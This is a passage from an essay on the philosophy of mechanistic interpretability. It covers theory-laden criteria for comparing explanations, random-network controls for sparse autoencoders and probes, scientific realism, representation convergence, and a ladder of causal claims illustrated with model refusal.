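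## Judging rival explanations when the standards carry theory too

An interpreter who learns new concepts may have to choose between two good explanations of the same network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi begin *Evaluating Explanations* with the permutation dispute, in which neither team could cite agreed criteria showing that its explanation was better. They propose such criteria in their Explanatory Virtues Framework, a list of properties that they think make an explanation more likely to be true. But criteria too can depend on background theory, in which case two interpreters could apply them correctly and still choose different explanations.

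### The Explanatory Virtues Framework

To qualify for comparison, an explanation must describe the network itself, refer to things that really exist inside it, follow a chain of causes step by step, and make predictions that could turn out to be false. For comparing explanations that meet these conditions, Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the virtues from four accounts of scientific explanation.

Bayesians judge an explanation by how probable it makes the data and how probable the explanation was before the data were seen. They also value precision, which is high when an explanation rules out most of what might have happened, and co-explanation, which measures how well it connects separate observations. Suppose that, under some explanation, two units always have the same value, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The probability that both are 1 is then ½, compared with ¼ if the units were unrelated.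 The connection doubles the probability, so the co-explanation is one bit.

Kuhn's standards are accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. A fruitful explanation accounts for data that nobody had when it was proposed. Deutsch adds that an explanation should be hard to vary, meaning that it no longer succeeds if its details are changed. On the nomological account, which goes back to Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, a good explanation appeals to general laws, such as the law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure.

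Many of the virtues have formulas. In the table, *x* is the data the interpreter fitted the explanation *E* to, *x*′ is later data, and *H* is an extra hypothesis added to *E* to deal with an awkward result.

| Property | Formula | What the interpreter has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *P*(*x* \| *E*) | The data to explain |
| Fruitfulness | *P*(*x*′ \| *E*) | The new data to test |
| Prior | *P*(*E* \| *B*) | Background theory |
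| Conciseness | *L*(*E* \| *B*) | Background theory |
| Parsimony | Number of entities in *E* | A rule for what counts as one entity |
| Hard-to-varyness | *E* is at a local maximum of log *P*(*x* \| *E*) − *k*(*E*) | A complexity measure *k* and a notation |
| Ad-hocness (a fault) | *P*(*H*) − *P*(*H* \| *E*, *B*) | Background theory |

Background theory *B* appears explicitly in three of the formulas. Hard-to-varyness instead contains a complexity measure, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave unspecified. If the measure is Kolmogorov complexity, it depends on the choice of programming language. A local maximum is an explanation that no small edit would improve, and what counts as a small edit depends on how the explanation is written. Even accuracy requires an added assumption, because "the hidden layer multiplies matrices" assigns no probability to any data until someone specifies how large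 the errors may be.

The formula for hard-to-varyness also doesn't penalize details that could be swapped for others, even though such details make an explanation easy to vary. In an example from Deutsch, a Greek myth explains winter by the sadness of the goddess Demeter, whose daughter visits Hades once a year. The myth is easy to vary because another goddess would do just as well. But the formula counts a change against an explanation only if the change raises the score, and swapping the goddess doesn't, because it affects neither accuracy nor complexity. An interpreter who relied on the formula would therefore catch only the details they could delete.

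Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and hard-to-varyness the most important virtues, but they give no formula for combining all the virtues and allow researchers with different goals to weigh them differently. Counting virtues would not work, because the step-by-step record of a network's arithmetic is accurate, precise, consistent and falsifiable but still a bad explanation. Kuhn thought that scientists who share all five of his criteria can reasonably disagree about which theory to prefer.

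### A ranking that reverses

The scan team's disagreement over direction 412 shows how much *B* can matter. The doctor thinks the direction is active when a scan shows an advanced tumour, and the technician thinks it is active when the scan includes a certain metal letter. Suppose they test both explanations on 100 scans, and each explanation assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of its predictions. A correct prediction adds 0.15 bits (−log₂ 0.9) to an explanation's total, and a wrong one adds 3.32 (−log₂ 0.1). If the tumour explanation is right about 95 scans and the letter explanation about 96, the totals are 31 bits for the tumour explanation and 28 for the letter explanation.

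We then add the length of each explanation. The doctor can state the tumour explanation in 12 bits, because she has a short term for advanced tumours, but needs 25 bits to describe the letter and where it appears. The technician needs 12 bits for the letter and 30 for the tumour. If length is the measure of complexity, the best explanation is the one with the lowest total.

| Interpreter | Tumour explanation | Letter explanation | Better explanation |
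|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 31 + 12 = 43 | 28 + 25 = 53 | Tumour |
| Technician | 31 + 30 = 61 | 28 + 12 = 40 | Letter |

Both have applied the same rule to the same scans without making a mistake. The doctor even prefers the explanation that fits slightly worse.

More evidence can remove the disagreement. Suppose the team finds scans with the letter and no tumour, and direction 412 is active on them. Each scan counts 3.32 bits against the tumour explanation and 0.15 against the letter explanation, so after four of them the doctor will prefer the letter explanation too. If the direction had stayed inactive, the technician would have switched to the tumour explanation after seven. The interpreters' backgrounds affect how much evidence they need, but the scans determine which explanation they eventually prefer.

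An interpreter can also count the same background theory twice. In the most efficient code for a person's beliefs, an explanation with prior probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so 12 bits correspond to a prior of 1 in 4,096. Someone who rewarded explanations for being short in this code, and then again for having a high prior, would be counting the prior twice. Length doesn't track the prior this way in ordinary language, where "the network is conscious" is very short but, to most people, not very probable.

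### Verdicts on four methods

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the framework to grade methods by how well each takes account of each virtue. Clustering does worst. It sorts inputs or activations into groups and uses a typical member to represent each group. The resulting explanation is simple and easy to test, but it describes no causes and may be badly wrong about unusual inputs.

They see both strengths and weaknesses in sparse autoencoders. One dictionary has to account for every activation from a layer, and researchers check it on new data. But some latents hardly affect the network's output, which makes them effectively free parameters, and researchers can enlarge the dictionary or allow more active latents without justifying the change.

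They favour a version that measures simplicity by description length instead of by the number of active latents. They say this avoids unwanted splitting, guides the choice of dictionary size and makes the explanation unique. How well it avoids unwanted latents probably depends on what the reader knows. In the example of the coloured shapes, picking one latent out of nine takes 3.17 bits and picking two out of six takes 3.91, so a dictionary of nine combinations uses 0.74 fewer bits per shape. Its three extra directions add 288 bits, at six numbers each and 16 bits per number, so the nine combinations give the shorter description once there are more than about 390 shapes. But a reader who already knows that every example has exactly one colour and one shape can pick the two latents in 3.17 bits, and for that reader the six original features always give the shorter description.

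Causal circuit analysis does well on causes and falsifiability. Researchers want a circuit to behave like the network, to keep doing so when they remove the same parts from both, and to contain nothing unnecessary, but they often can't meet all three criteria. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate the method poorly on unification and general laws because researchers mostly study one circuit at a time and have few principles for predicting which circuits a network will contain.

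The best of these standards is compact proofs, the quickly computed accuracy guarantees that Wu and colleagues used on the permutation networks. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tried the approach on one-layer transformers that output the largest of several numbers. Greater understanding of the network led to proofs that needed less computation, and a higher guaranteed accuracy indicated a more faithful explanation.

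Compact proofs depend less on the reader than the other standards do, because they replace *L*(*E* | *B*) with computing time, which is the same for a doctor and a number theorist. Two teams with different concepts could therefore accept the same score. But a fast proof may be very hard for a person to follow, so the score doesn't measure understanding. The result also depends on how someone fills the gaps when turning a verbal explanation into a program, as it did for the coset account. Even a valid guarantee doesn't show that the explanation is true.

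The approach is also hard to extend to much larger models, for which researchers do not yet know how to get useful guarantees. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* identifies small errors with no pattern as the main obstacle, because a worst-case proof has to assume they accumulate from step to step.

### Tests on random networks

Chadwick tested Pettersson's assistants with runs in which no particle could reach the screen. Interpreters can run a similar test by applying their method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the method still produces a convincing explanation, then a convincing explanation of a trained network is only weak evidence about what that network learned.

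Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested sparse autoencoders in this way on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared trained models with the same models before training, and with versions whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a further control, they kept the trained weights but gave the model a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, so even two occurrences of "the" had unrelated vectors. They then had a language model label 100 latents per autoencoder and test the labels.

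For the largest model, the labels worked about as well on the random networks as on the trained one. When every token got a new random vector, the labels did little better than chance. Trained and random networks differed more in the smallest models. The labels may work on random networks because text already has a lot of structure before a network processes it. A random layer changes the vector for "the" in the same way each time, so an autoencoder can still find a latent for it. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

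They did find one measure that separated trained models from random ones, the entropy of a latent's activity over different tokens. This entropy is 0 if the latent responds to a single token and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. It rose in the later layers of trained models, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in random models. They conclude that a high average score for labels does not show that an autoencoder has found learned features. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

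*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, considerably revised since) applies the same idea to several methods. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis tested a great many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for chance matches, so some seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

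The paper's equivalent of the dead salmon is BERT with random weights. The experiment was to average the model's activations for each of 300 sentences from film reviews, then look for components that correlated with whether the review was positive. Some passed the usual significance test, meaning that chance alone would produce a correlation that strong less than 5 per cent of the time. About ten of every 200 such tests on noise should pass, and a standard correction for multiple tests would probably remove them. A probe on the same random activations also predicted sentiment better than guessing, which is harder to attribute to chance.

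The remedy is to compare the trained network with many random ones. If *r* out of *N* random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + *r*) / (*N* + 1).

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is therefore about 0.01. The paper reports three such comparisons:

- **Sentiment in film reviews.** Probes on trained BERT beat guessing at every layer, but at no layer could the test distinguish them from probes on random BERTs.
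- **Parts of speech.** Only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than random networks.
- **Locations of places.** In Pythia 160M, the trained embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variance in places' coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones.

A researcher can use such a control to reject an inference, such as concluding from a good probe score that BERT learned to compute sentiment. The control does not show that trained BERT lacks information about sentiment or never uses it. Much of the information about parts of speech, for example, is already in the embeddings and survives random layers.

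When a trained network does beat the random ones, we learn that training made a difference, but not which explanation of the difference is right. Both accounts of the permutation networks would pass this test, because a random network can't combine permutations. The researcher also has to decide what to randomise. Randomising everything except the trained embeddings, for instance, tests whether the later layers add anything. These decisions involve theory, but rival theorists can easily agree to run several controls.

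### Randomising the method

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values and left the language model unchanged. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for label quality, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 for detecting concepts with single latents, compared with 0.72, and 0.73 for changing one fact about a subject without changing others, compared with 0.72.

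This is good evidence that the scores are a weak guide to whether an autoencoder has found the right features. But the version that usually came closest was only partly random. Training could move each direction until its cosine with the starting direction fell to 0.8, so up to 36 per cent of its squared length could be learned. When the directions were fixed, the score for changing facts was between 0.57 and 0.62. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a verdict on the autoencoders themselves.

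They also tested four designs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four accounted for 71 per cent of the variance, so an interpreter who judged them by accuracy alone would have rated them equally. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, while TopK recovered 43 per cent.

It is hard to remove theory from one part of a test without introducing it in another. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) wanted to test latents without relying on written labels. They asked a language model to write new texts like those that activate a latent, then checked whether the latent activated on them. Of 1,347 latents whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts. The new texts seem to have been good. Human raters judged 79 per cent of those that failed to activate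 a latent to be indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83 per cent of further real examples.

The test needs a language model and human raters to decide which texts are alike, even though it doesn't need a label. A latent that followed a rule narrower than any human concept, as in the imagined case of violated expectations, would fail to respond to many texts that people consider similar. It would then get a low score even if it matched the network's own variable perfectly.

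### Declaring the task

Since no test is free of assumptions, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers state them. An explanation should come with a declaration of its queries (the questions it has to answer about the network, and how much each one counts), its admissible forms (such as linear probes or circuits), and its measure of error, *D*. The best explanation is the admissible one with the lowest average error:

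error(*E*) = average over queries *q* of *D*(network's answer to *q*, *E*'s answer to *q*).

The interchange test is a special case. The queries are interchange interventions, the admissible forms are ways of matching an algorithm to the network, and *D* is 1 if the algorithm and the network give different answers and 0 if they agree. The algorithm that agreed with the radiologists' network on 9 of 16 interventions therefore has an average error of 7/16.

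Once a researcher has fixed all three choices, the best explanation no longer depends on who is looking for it. The choices still involve theory. The explanatory virtues, for example, become limits on the admissible forms or a prior over them. A researcher can even choose a task on which a favourite explanation comes out best, but readers can see that choice and treat it as an assumption. They may also see that a choice was bad. If a researcher admits only features that are directions, and even the best such explanation has a large error, then something is wrong with the restriction.

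Several explanations may tie for the lowest error, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons. Underspecification means that many models fit the same observations. It mainly affects methods that predict things from activations, such as probes and sparse autoencoders, and researchers can reduce it by allowing fewer forms of explanation. Overdetermination means that the network contains several mechanisms, each sufficient for the behaviour. It mainly affects methods for finding causes, and to reduce it researchers need to test the network in more ways, usually by adding interventions.

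### Two circuits exchanged by a symmetry

An appendix to the paper gives a small example of overdetermination. A network receives an input of 0 or 1. Two units, *g* and *h*, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A candidate circuit keeps one unit, both or neither, and sets the rest to 0.

| | Output for input 1 | Output for input 0 with *g* set to 1 | Output for input 0 with *h* set to 1 |
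|---|---|---|---|
| The network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with neither unit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Circuit with *g* only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with *h* only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both units | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the interpreter considers only ordinary inputs, every circuit with at least one unit is perfect. A preference for small circuits rules out the circuit with both units and leaves the two with one unit each. But swapping *g* and *h* leaves the network unchanged, so any criterion that treats the units alike, including simplicity, must give these two circuits the same score. Choosing whichever unit comes first in the diagram would be arbitrary, so the interpreter should report that either unit is enough.

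Interventions show which circuit is correct. When the input is 0 and the interpreter sets *g* to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only *h* still outputs 0. The circuit with only *g* fails in the same way when the interpreter changes *h*. Only the circuit with both units is always right, and an interpreter who preferred small circuits would already have ruled it out. Simplicity is therefore a poor guide when an interpreter applies it before running enough tests.

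If at least one admissible explanation is exactly right, adding queries can only reduce the number of explanations that fit, so dropping queries cannot make an explanation unique. The interventions to add were obvious in this example, but in a large network, a spare mechanism may take over only in some contexts, and finding the interventions that reveal it is an unsolved problem. Méloux et al. and Sutter et al. showed that interchange interventions are not always enough either.

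### Which disagreements the standards can settle

Interpreters can settle a disagreement if their explanations imply different answers to a question that both sides accept as fair and can test on the network. The doctor and the technician can do this even though they start with different rankings, and so can two people who favour *g* and *h*. They need to share only the question and a way of telling whether an answer is right, not a background theory.

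The two interpreters of the radiologists' network have no such question. Each can translate every intervention into the other's terms, so their explanations always have the same error. Declaring the task would show them that they disagree about which forms are admissible, and that further measurements won't help.

In other cases, interpreters accept the same questions but weigh them differently. Suppose one explanation is wrong on 2 per cent of ordinary inputs and 30 per cent of interventions, and another is wrong on 10 per cent of each. A researcher who gives ordinary inputs nine-tenths of the weight gets weighted average errors of 4.8 and 10 per cent and chooses the first explanation. A researcher who weighs the two equally gets 16 and 10 per cent and chooses the second. If the first researcher wants to predict the network's behaviour and the second wants to edit it, each has made a good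 choice for that purpose.

This answer will not satisfy someone who believes the network runs one particular algorithm and wants to know which one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats that belief as compatible with its scheme, but points out that anyone who claims to have found the algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. A low average error is not enough if an incompatible explanation has the same error.

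## Whether findings can be neutral between theories

Realists about explanations think there is a fact about how a network works, such as which particular algorithm it runs, whether or not anyone has the concepts to state it. Others look for common ground between theories in the results of interventions, or in concepts that networks and humans share. Still others doubt that interpreters need to know what a network is really doing if they can predict and control it.

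### The No Miracles Argument, used twice

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are realists, although they hold that explanations are theory-laden. They consider an interpreter's explanation faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation, the ideal explanation in terms of the network's own learned structure.

They argue that there is something to match by adapting the No Miracles Argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made for science in general. Putnam argued from the success of scientific theories that the theories are approximately true and that the unseen things they mention, such as electrons, exist.

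Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this reasoning first to the network and then to the interpreter's explanation of it:

1. Trained networks make accurate predictions about inputs outside their training data.
2. This would be a miracle unless their representations and computations corresponded, at least roughly, to things and regularities in the world.
3. So networks contain real representations, and each network has an ur-explanation for interpreters to find.
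4. Suppose that an interpreter's explanation accurately predicts the activations at every layer, and that these activations pass the tests for representation (information, use and misrepresentation).
5. This would be a miracle if the explanation were far from the ur-explanation.
6. So the interpreter's explanation is approximately the ur-explanation.

Their example of an explanation that meets the condition in step 4 is that a network adds numbers as angles on circles. They accept that many other explanations match their networks less well from layer to layer.

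Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher who rejects realism, answered the original argument by saying that scientists keep the theories that succeed and discard the others, so the success of the survivors needs no further explanation. Training selects weights in the same way. This selection explains a network's success on its training data, but not its success on new data, which is the subject of step 1. However, new data often share accidental features with the training data. If the hospital's network detects advanced tumours by the metal letter in the corner, it will do well on next year's scans from the same clinics. It would then be tracking something real, as in step 3, but it would be tracking the letter rather than the tumour. So the argument gives some reason to think that successful networks represent real things, but much less reason to think that they represent the things an interpreter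 has in mind.

Steps 4 to 6 also depend on how many wrong explanations would pass the same test. Suppose interpreters have 1,000 candidate explanations, of which 10 are approximately right. All 10 pass, and so do 5 per cent of the others, about 50. An explanation that passes then has only a 17 per cent chance of being approximately right, even though the test rejects 95 per cent of the wrong ones. Critics of the No Miracles Argument say that anyone who concludes from the low error rate alone that a passing explanation is probably right commits the base rate fallacy.

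Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a version of the argument by Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann that avoids the fallacy by accounting for how often theories in a field succeed. If half of all the explanations that interpreters tried passed, and wrong ones passed only 5 per cent of the time, about 95 per cent of those that passed would have to be right. To use this in interpretability, someone would have to count the failed attempts, which researchers seldom publish, and find out how often wrong explanations pass. The work on random networks suggests that this rate is high for some popular tests, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the significance levels researchers use in practice may be much too lenient.

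They also claim that the ur-explanation is unique, and cite this same argument as support. But the argument does not rule out two different explanations that both predict the activations well, so uniqueness is an additional assumption.

### Whether realism fits with theory-ladenness

Realism and theory-ladenness are compatible. A network that multiplies by adding logarithms does so even if its interpreter has never heard of logarithms. The interpreter's concepts would limit which explanations they can reach, without affecting which one is correct.

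The trouble comes from measuring faithfulness, which means comparing what an explanation predicts at each layer with the network's activations there.

Most explanations don't predict activations directly. "The network adds angles on five circles" gives five positions, whereas the network's embedding of a number is a list of 128 values. To compare the two, the interpreter has to specify a mapping between them, like the mappings used to match algorithms to networks. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any reversible mapping is allowed, almost any algorithm will match. If only linear mappings are allowed, faithfulness depends on a theory about how networks store information. The interpreter's theory therefore affects both what counts as a match and which matches the interpreter can find.

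A record of the network's arithmetic, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the straightforward explanation, needs no mapping. For the radiologists' network with votes of 1 and 0, the record is:

*a* = max(0, 1 − 0) = 1

*b* = max(0, 0 − 1) = 0

*y* = 1 + 0 = 1

Every predicted value equals the actual value, so this record is perfectly faithful. Yet it doesn't mention disagreement, and a person could read all four such records without noticing that the network detects disagreement. The addition network has 12,769 such records. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about theories of how networks learn, comparing a theory that describes everything to a map as large as the world.

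Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that such records are usually poor explanations, but the records pose a problem for their definitions. They define faithfulness both as matching the ur-explanation and as matching the activations, and the record matches the activations exactly. If that makes the record the ur-explanation, every network has a unique ur-explanation, but a useless one. If the ur-explanation is something shorter, as they clearly intend, someone has to decide what it may leave out.

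The addition network shows that this is a real decision. An explanation of its embedding should include the sixth frequency, which the later layers hardly use. An explanation of the answers can probably omit it, and an explanation of the exact scores would have to include many smaller remainders as well. Each explanation describes the network's own structure better at one level of precision than at another.

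A more modest realism is compatible with theory-ladenness, though it gives up the idea of a single ideal explanation that every other explanation approximates. Once someone has fixed the inputs, the permitted error, the kinds of mapping and the language of description, it is a matter of fact, not preference, which explanations are accurate and which accurate one is shortest. Two explanations may tie for shortest, and different choices may change which one is shortest.

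Realists could test steps 4 to 6 on networks whose algorithms are known because an engineer wrote the weights by hand. One team would build the networks, and another would explain them without being told the algorithms. If explanations that predicted every layer's activations often described the wrong algorithm, realists should stop inferring that an explanation is true because it predicts well. Two explanations of the same ordinary trained network would refute uniqueness if they were equally short, equally accurate under every intervention, and impossible to restate as descriptions of the same process.

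### What interventions settle

Setting unit *a* to 0 when only the first radiologist reports a tumour changes the output from 1 to 0. This happens whether the interpreter calls *a* "the first radiologist alone", "half of a disagreement detector" or nothing. Fodor hoped perception would give rival theorists shared evidence. Interventions seem better suited to this, because they don't require theorists to agree about how anything looks. Since researchers can measure everything inside a network, Simon and colleagues think the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than hidden facts.

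But to find out what *a* does, an interpreter has to choose a value to replace it with. Two common choices are 0 and the average of *a*, which is 0.25 if the four combinations of votes are equally common. The interpreter also has to decide what counts as a change in behaviour. Suppose the hospital calls in a third radiologist whenever the output exceeds some threshold. The table lists the mistakes each intervention causes.

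| | Threshold just above 0 | Threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Set *a* to 0 | Misses the first radiologist's lone reports | Misses the first radiologist's lone reports |
| Set *a* to 0.25 | False alarms whenever the radiologists agree | Misses the first radiologist's lone reports |

With the average value and the low threshold, removing *a* causes no missed disagreements. An interpreter who saw only that result might conclude that *a* prevents false alarms, while one who saw any of the other results would conclude that *a* detects disagreements.

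A variable's effect also depends on what the interpreter holds fixed. Changing the difference *d* = *a* − *b* has no effect on the output if we hold the sum *a* + *b* fixed. But if we raise *d* by 1 while holding *a* fixed, *b* must fall by 1, and the output falls by 1. So the effect of *d* on the output is undefined until the interpreter specifies which other variable is held fixed, and that choice depends on which variables they think the network has.

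Similar choices arise in large models. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position*, a paper on what causal evidence can support, that a measured effect may reflect where a replacement activation came from, how strongly the researcher applied it, and how the rest of the network handles an unusual value. They also discuss a feature that someone calls "honesty" because it distinguishes honest from dishonest answers in a set of examples. If the honest examples are also more formal, "formality" might be an equally good name for the feature. Adding its direction to the model's activations could make answers both more honest and more formal, but a researcher who measures only honesty will report only the change in honesty.

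The remaining findings are conditional. "If *a* is set to 0.25 and the threshold is just above 0, the network raises false alarms on two of the four inputs" is neutral between theories, because anyone can check it without believing anything about radiologists. "The job of *a* is to detect lone reports" is not neutral. In Bogen and Woodward's terms, the first statement is a report of data, and the second is an inference to a phenomenon.

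This concession is limited, because an interpreter can try many replacement values, thresholds and sets of inputs, and see which conclusions hold throughout. In the table, three of the four results agree, and the fourth differs because it uses an average of 0.25, a value that *a* never takes. Rival theorists can agree in advance on a range of interventions, and a conclusion that holds under all of them doesn't depend on any one theorist's choice. It may still depend on an assumption behind the whole range, such as the assumption that every intervention should change a single direction.

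Conditional findings would fail to be neutral between theories only if two teams carried out exactly the same intervention and got different numbers, which hardly ever happens except through rounding errors or random sampling. Some people hope for more, that interventions will reveal a part's role without help from theory. They should give up this hope if reasonable choices of intervention regularly indicated different roles for the same parts of real models, and nobody could explain the differences in the way the table's exception can be explained.

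### Whether networks and humans converge

An interpreter's concepts would matter less if networks used the same ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two claims about this. The universality of learned concepts says that, at sufficient scale, all neural systems develop the same concepts, perhaps only if they share an environment or task. The universality of learnable concepts is weaker and says that humans can come to understand a network's concepts even if they start with different ones. If the first claim is true, interpreters already have the concepts they need. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that people and networks currently use different concepts.

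The best-known evidence for the first claim concerns the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, networks' representations become more alike as the networks get larger and better at prediction, even when one network learns from text and another from images. Huh and colleagues named it after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances because they propose that the networks are converging on the structure of the world that produced the texts and images. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that the No Miracles Argument could explain this convergence, since networks that predict well would have to approximate the same truth.

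Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models using captioned images. For each item, they listed its nearest neighbours in each model's activations and calculated the share of neighbours that the two lists had in common. A score of 1 means that the lists are always identical. If each list contains ten neighbours from about a thousand items, unrelated models will score about 0.01 by chance. Better language models matched vision models more closely. The highest score was about 0.16, which is far above chance but far below 1, and Huh and colleagues left open how to interpret it.

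Other measures compare the overall arrangement of the items. A popular one, centred kernel alignment, asks whether pairs of items that are similar in one model are also similar in the other. It too runs from 0 to 1, but unrelated models can score much higher than 0. If two models represent *n* items by completely random lists of *d* numbers each, the expected score of the usual version is approximately

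*d* / (*n* + *d*).

Two random representations of 1,000 items score about 0.09 if each item's list has 100 numbers, 0.5 if it has 1,000, and 0.8 if it has 4,000. A researcher who compared small models with each other, and then did the same for large models, could therefore see steady convergence where there was none.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected for this kind of effect by shuffling the items in one model, so that they no longer matched those in the other, and measuring how high the scores were by chance. After the correction, mainly the agreement about near neighbours remained. Their revised claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, is that networks converge on which things are close to each other but not on one overall arrangement.

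Even if the original hypothesis were true, interpreters could still disagree about which features networks use. Both kinds of measure compare distances or angles between items, which rotations and reflections preserve. Apart from a change of scale, replacing *a* and *b* with their sum and difference is a rotation or a reflection. So if one network used *a* and *b* and another used the rescaled sum and difference, they would get a perfect similarity score. An interpreter therefore can't work out which features to look for from similarity scores alone, even perfect ones.

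Networks may also agree because many learn from overlapping data, with similar designs and the same training objective, rather than because of the structure of the world. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, describe a case in which changing the objective changed what networks learned. To turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, English speakers move "can", the auxiliary verb of the main clause. A network that learned to move the first auxiliary verb would produce "Is the boy who smiling can swim?" In 2018, Tom McCoy and colleagues found that networks trained to form questions learned this kind of rule, based on word order. In 2025, Kabir Ahuja and colleagues used the same training data with a different objective, and their networks learned the rule based on clauses, so the data alone did not determine which concept the networks acquired.

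The same paper provides the best case for convergence in a particular field. Futrell and Mahowald argue that anyone who wants to understand how language works, in a brain or in a language model, in practice has to use concepts from linguistics "or else reinvent them". This need for linguistics supports theory-ladenness. But if interpreters who had never studied linguistics would reinvent the same concepts, then the concepts reflect the subject itself and not only the background of the people who started with them. Futrell and Mahowald cite experiments in which researchers found hierarchical structure in language models by probing and intervention, along with representations that carry over between languages. They also say that the models' analyses of sentences can be wrong and don't always generalise as people's do.

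Most of the researchers in those experiments knew some linguistics and were looking for structures it describes, so the experiments don't show whether people without that background would come up with the same concepts. Someone could test this by asking people who know mathematics but no linguistics to explain how a language model handles questions or agreement between verbs and subjects. It would be good evidence for convergence if they kept arriving at something like clauses and subjects, and good evidence against it if they could predict the effects of interventions just as well in quite different terms.

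Finally, two networks might share a concept that no person has, as Pierucci and colleagues noted, so similarity between networks doesn't show that humans can understand their concepts. The convergence argument also needs a comparison between networks and people. People who hold that all capable systems develop the same concepts should give up that view if networks got better at a task while their representations grew less alike, after suitable corrections for chance. They should stop using it to reassure interpreters if many networks shared a feature and every attempt to teach it to people failed.

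### Features as instruments

Pragmatists judge an idea by the difference it makes in practice. If a direction reliably makes a model more polite, a pragmatist has no reason to ask whether it is really the model's concept of politeness.

Constructive empiricism, which van Fraassen set out in 1980, leads to similar conclusions for different reasons. It holds that science aims for empirically adequate theories, meaning theories that are right about everything people can observe. Someone can accept a theory of electrons as empirically adequate and design experiments with it without believing that electrons exist.

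The line between the observable and the unobservable is hard to draw in a neural network. Anyone can calculate the value of a sparse autoencoder latent from the activations, so the latent is not hidden in the way an electron is. But nobody can directly observe whether the network computes with that quantity or only contains numbers from which it can be calculated. A constructive empiricist can use the latent to predict and steer the model without taking a position on that question.

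In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues defended a practical version of this approach. They recommended that researchers judge progress by measurable tasks on which success would bring them closer to an ultimate goal. Their proposal responds to a real problem, because researchers have spent years improving sparsity and reconstruction scores that turned out to be weak evidence about anything else.

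Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a chosen task is informative about the goal only if it rules out internal structures that would succeed on the task but fail on the goal. Direction 412 might detect advanced tumours very well at the hospital where the team tested it, but if it responds to the metal letter, it will fail at a hospital that doesn't use the letter. Researchers have seen similar failures in language models. Some edits to a model's knowledge stop working when a user rephrases the question, and probes that read sparse autoencoder latents have failed on new kinds of data.

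A pragmatist can fairly answer that the team should have tested the direction at more hospitals, but the team has to know that hospitals matter. An explanation in terms of the letter lets the team predict where the detector will fail, which a record of past success doesn't. For someone who wants to know how a model will behave in untested conditions, such predictions are the main practical reason to care what goes on inside it.

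### A ladder of claims

Joshi and colleagues want interpreters to say exactly which claim their evidence supports. They use a three-rung ladder that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for causal claims in general, and illustrate it with refusal, a model's tendency to turn down harmful requests. Prompts designed to get around refusal are called jailbreaks.

| Rung | Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
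|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations | Someone can read refusal from this layer | The model represents or computes refusal there |
| Intervention | Replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The replacement affects refusal on the tested prompts | This is the only mechanism, or it will work against new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | For one prompt that got a harmful answer, a particular change would have produced a refusal | The change would have prevented this answer | The change would work on other prompts |

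Evidence from a higher rung of the ladder isn't enough to single out one explanation. When replacing the activations of one group of components changes a model's answer, replacing those of another group might have the same effect, as with the two units that each copied the input. So the experiment supports the claim that this group can change the answer, but not that it is the mechanism. Joshi and colleagues ask interpreters to state which alternative explanations remain.

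They seem to overstate how hard the third rung is. They say that counterfactual claims are mostly impossible to verify without controlled supervision, and that replacing activations is not enough because it comes without a structural model of what stays fixed. But an interpreter can run a network again on the same prompt, with the same random seed, and change one activation, whereas a doctor can't both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated. The network is its own structural model at the level of activations, so the counterfactual has an exact answer. Counterfactuals about concepts are still hard to verify, for instance whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, because nobody knows exactly which activations would then have been different.

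Joshi and colleagues examined 185 claims from 50 interpretability papers to see how carefully researchers word them. They placed each claim's wording and the method behind it on the ladder, and found that 53.5 per cent of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supported. In a typical case, researchers train a probe and write that the model "encodes" a property.

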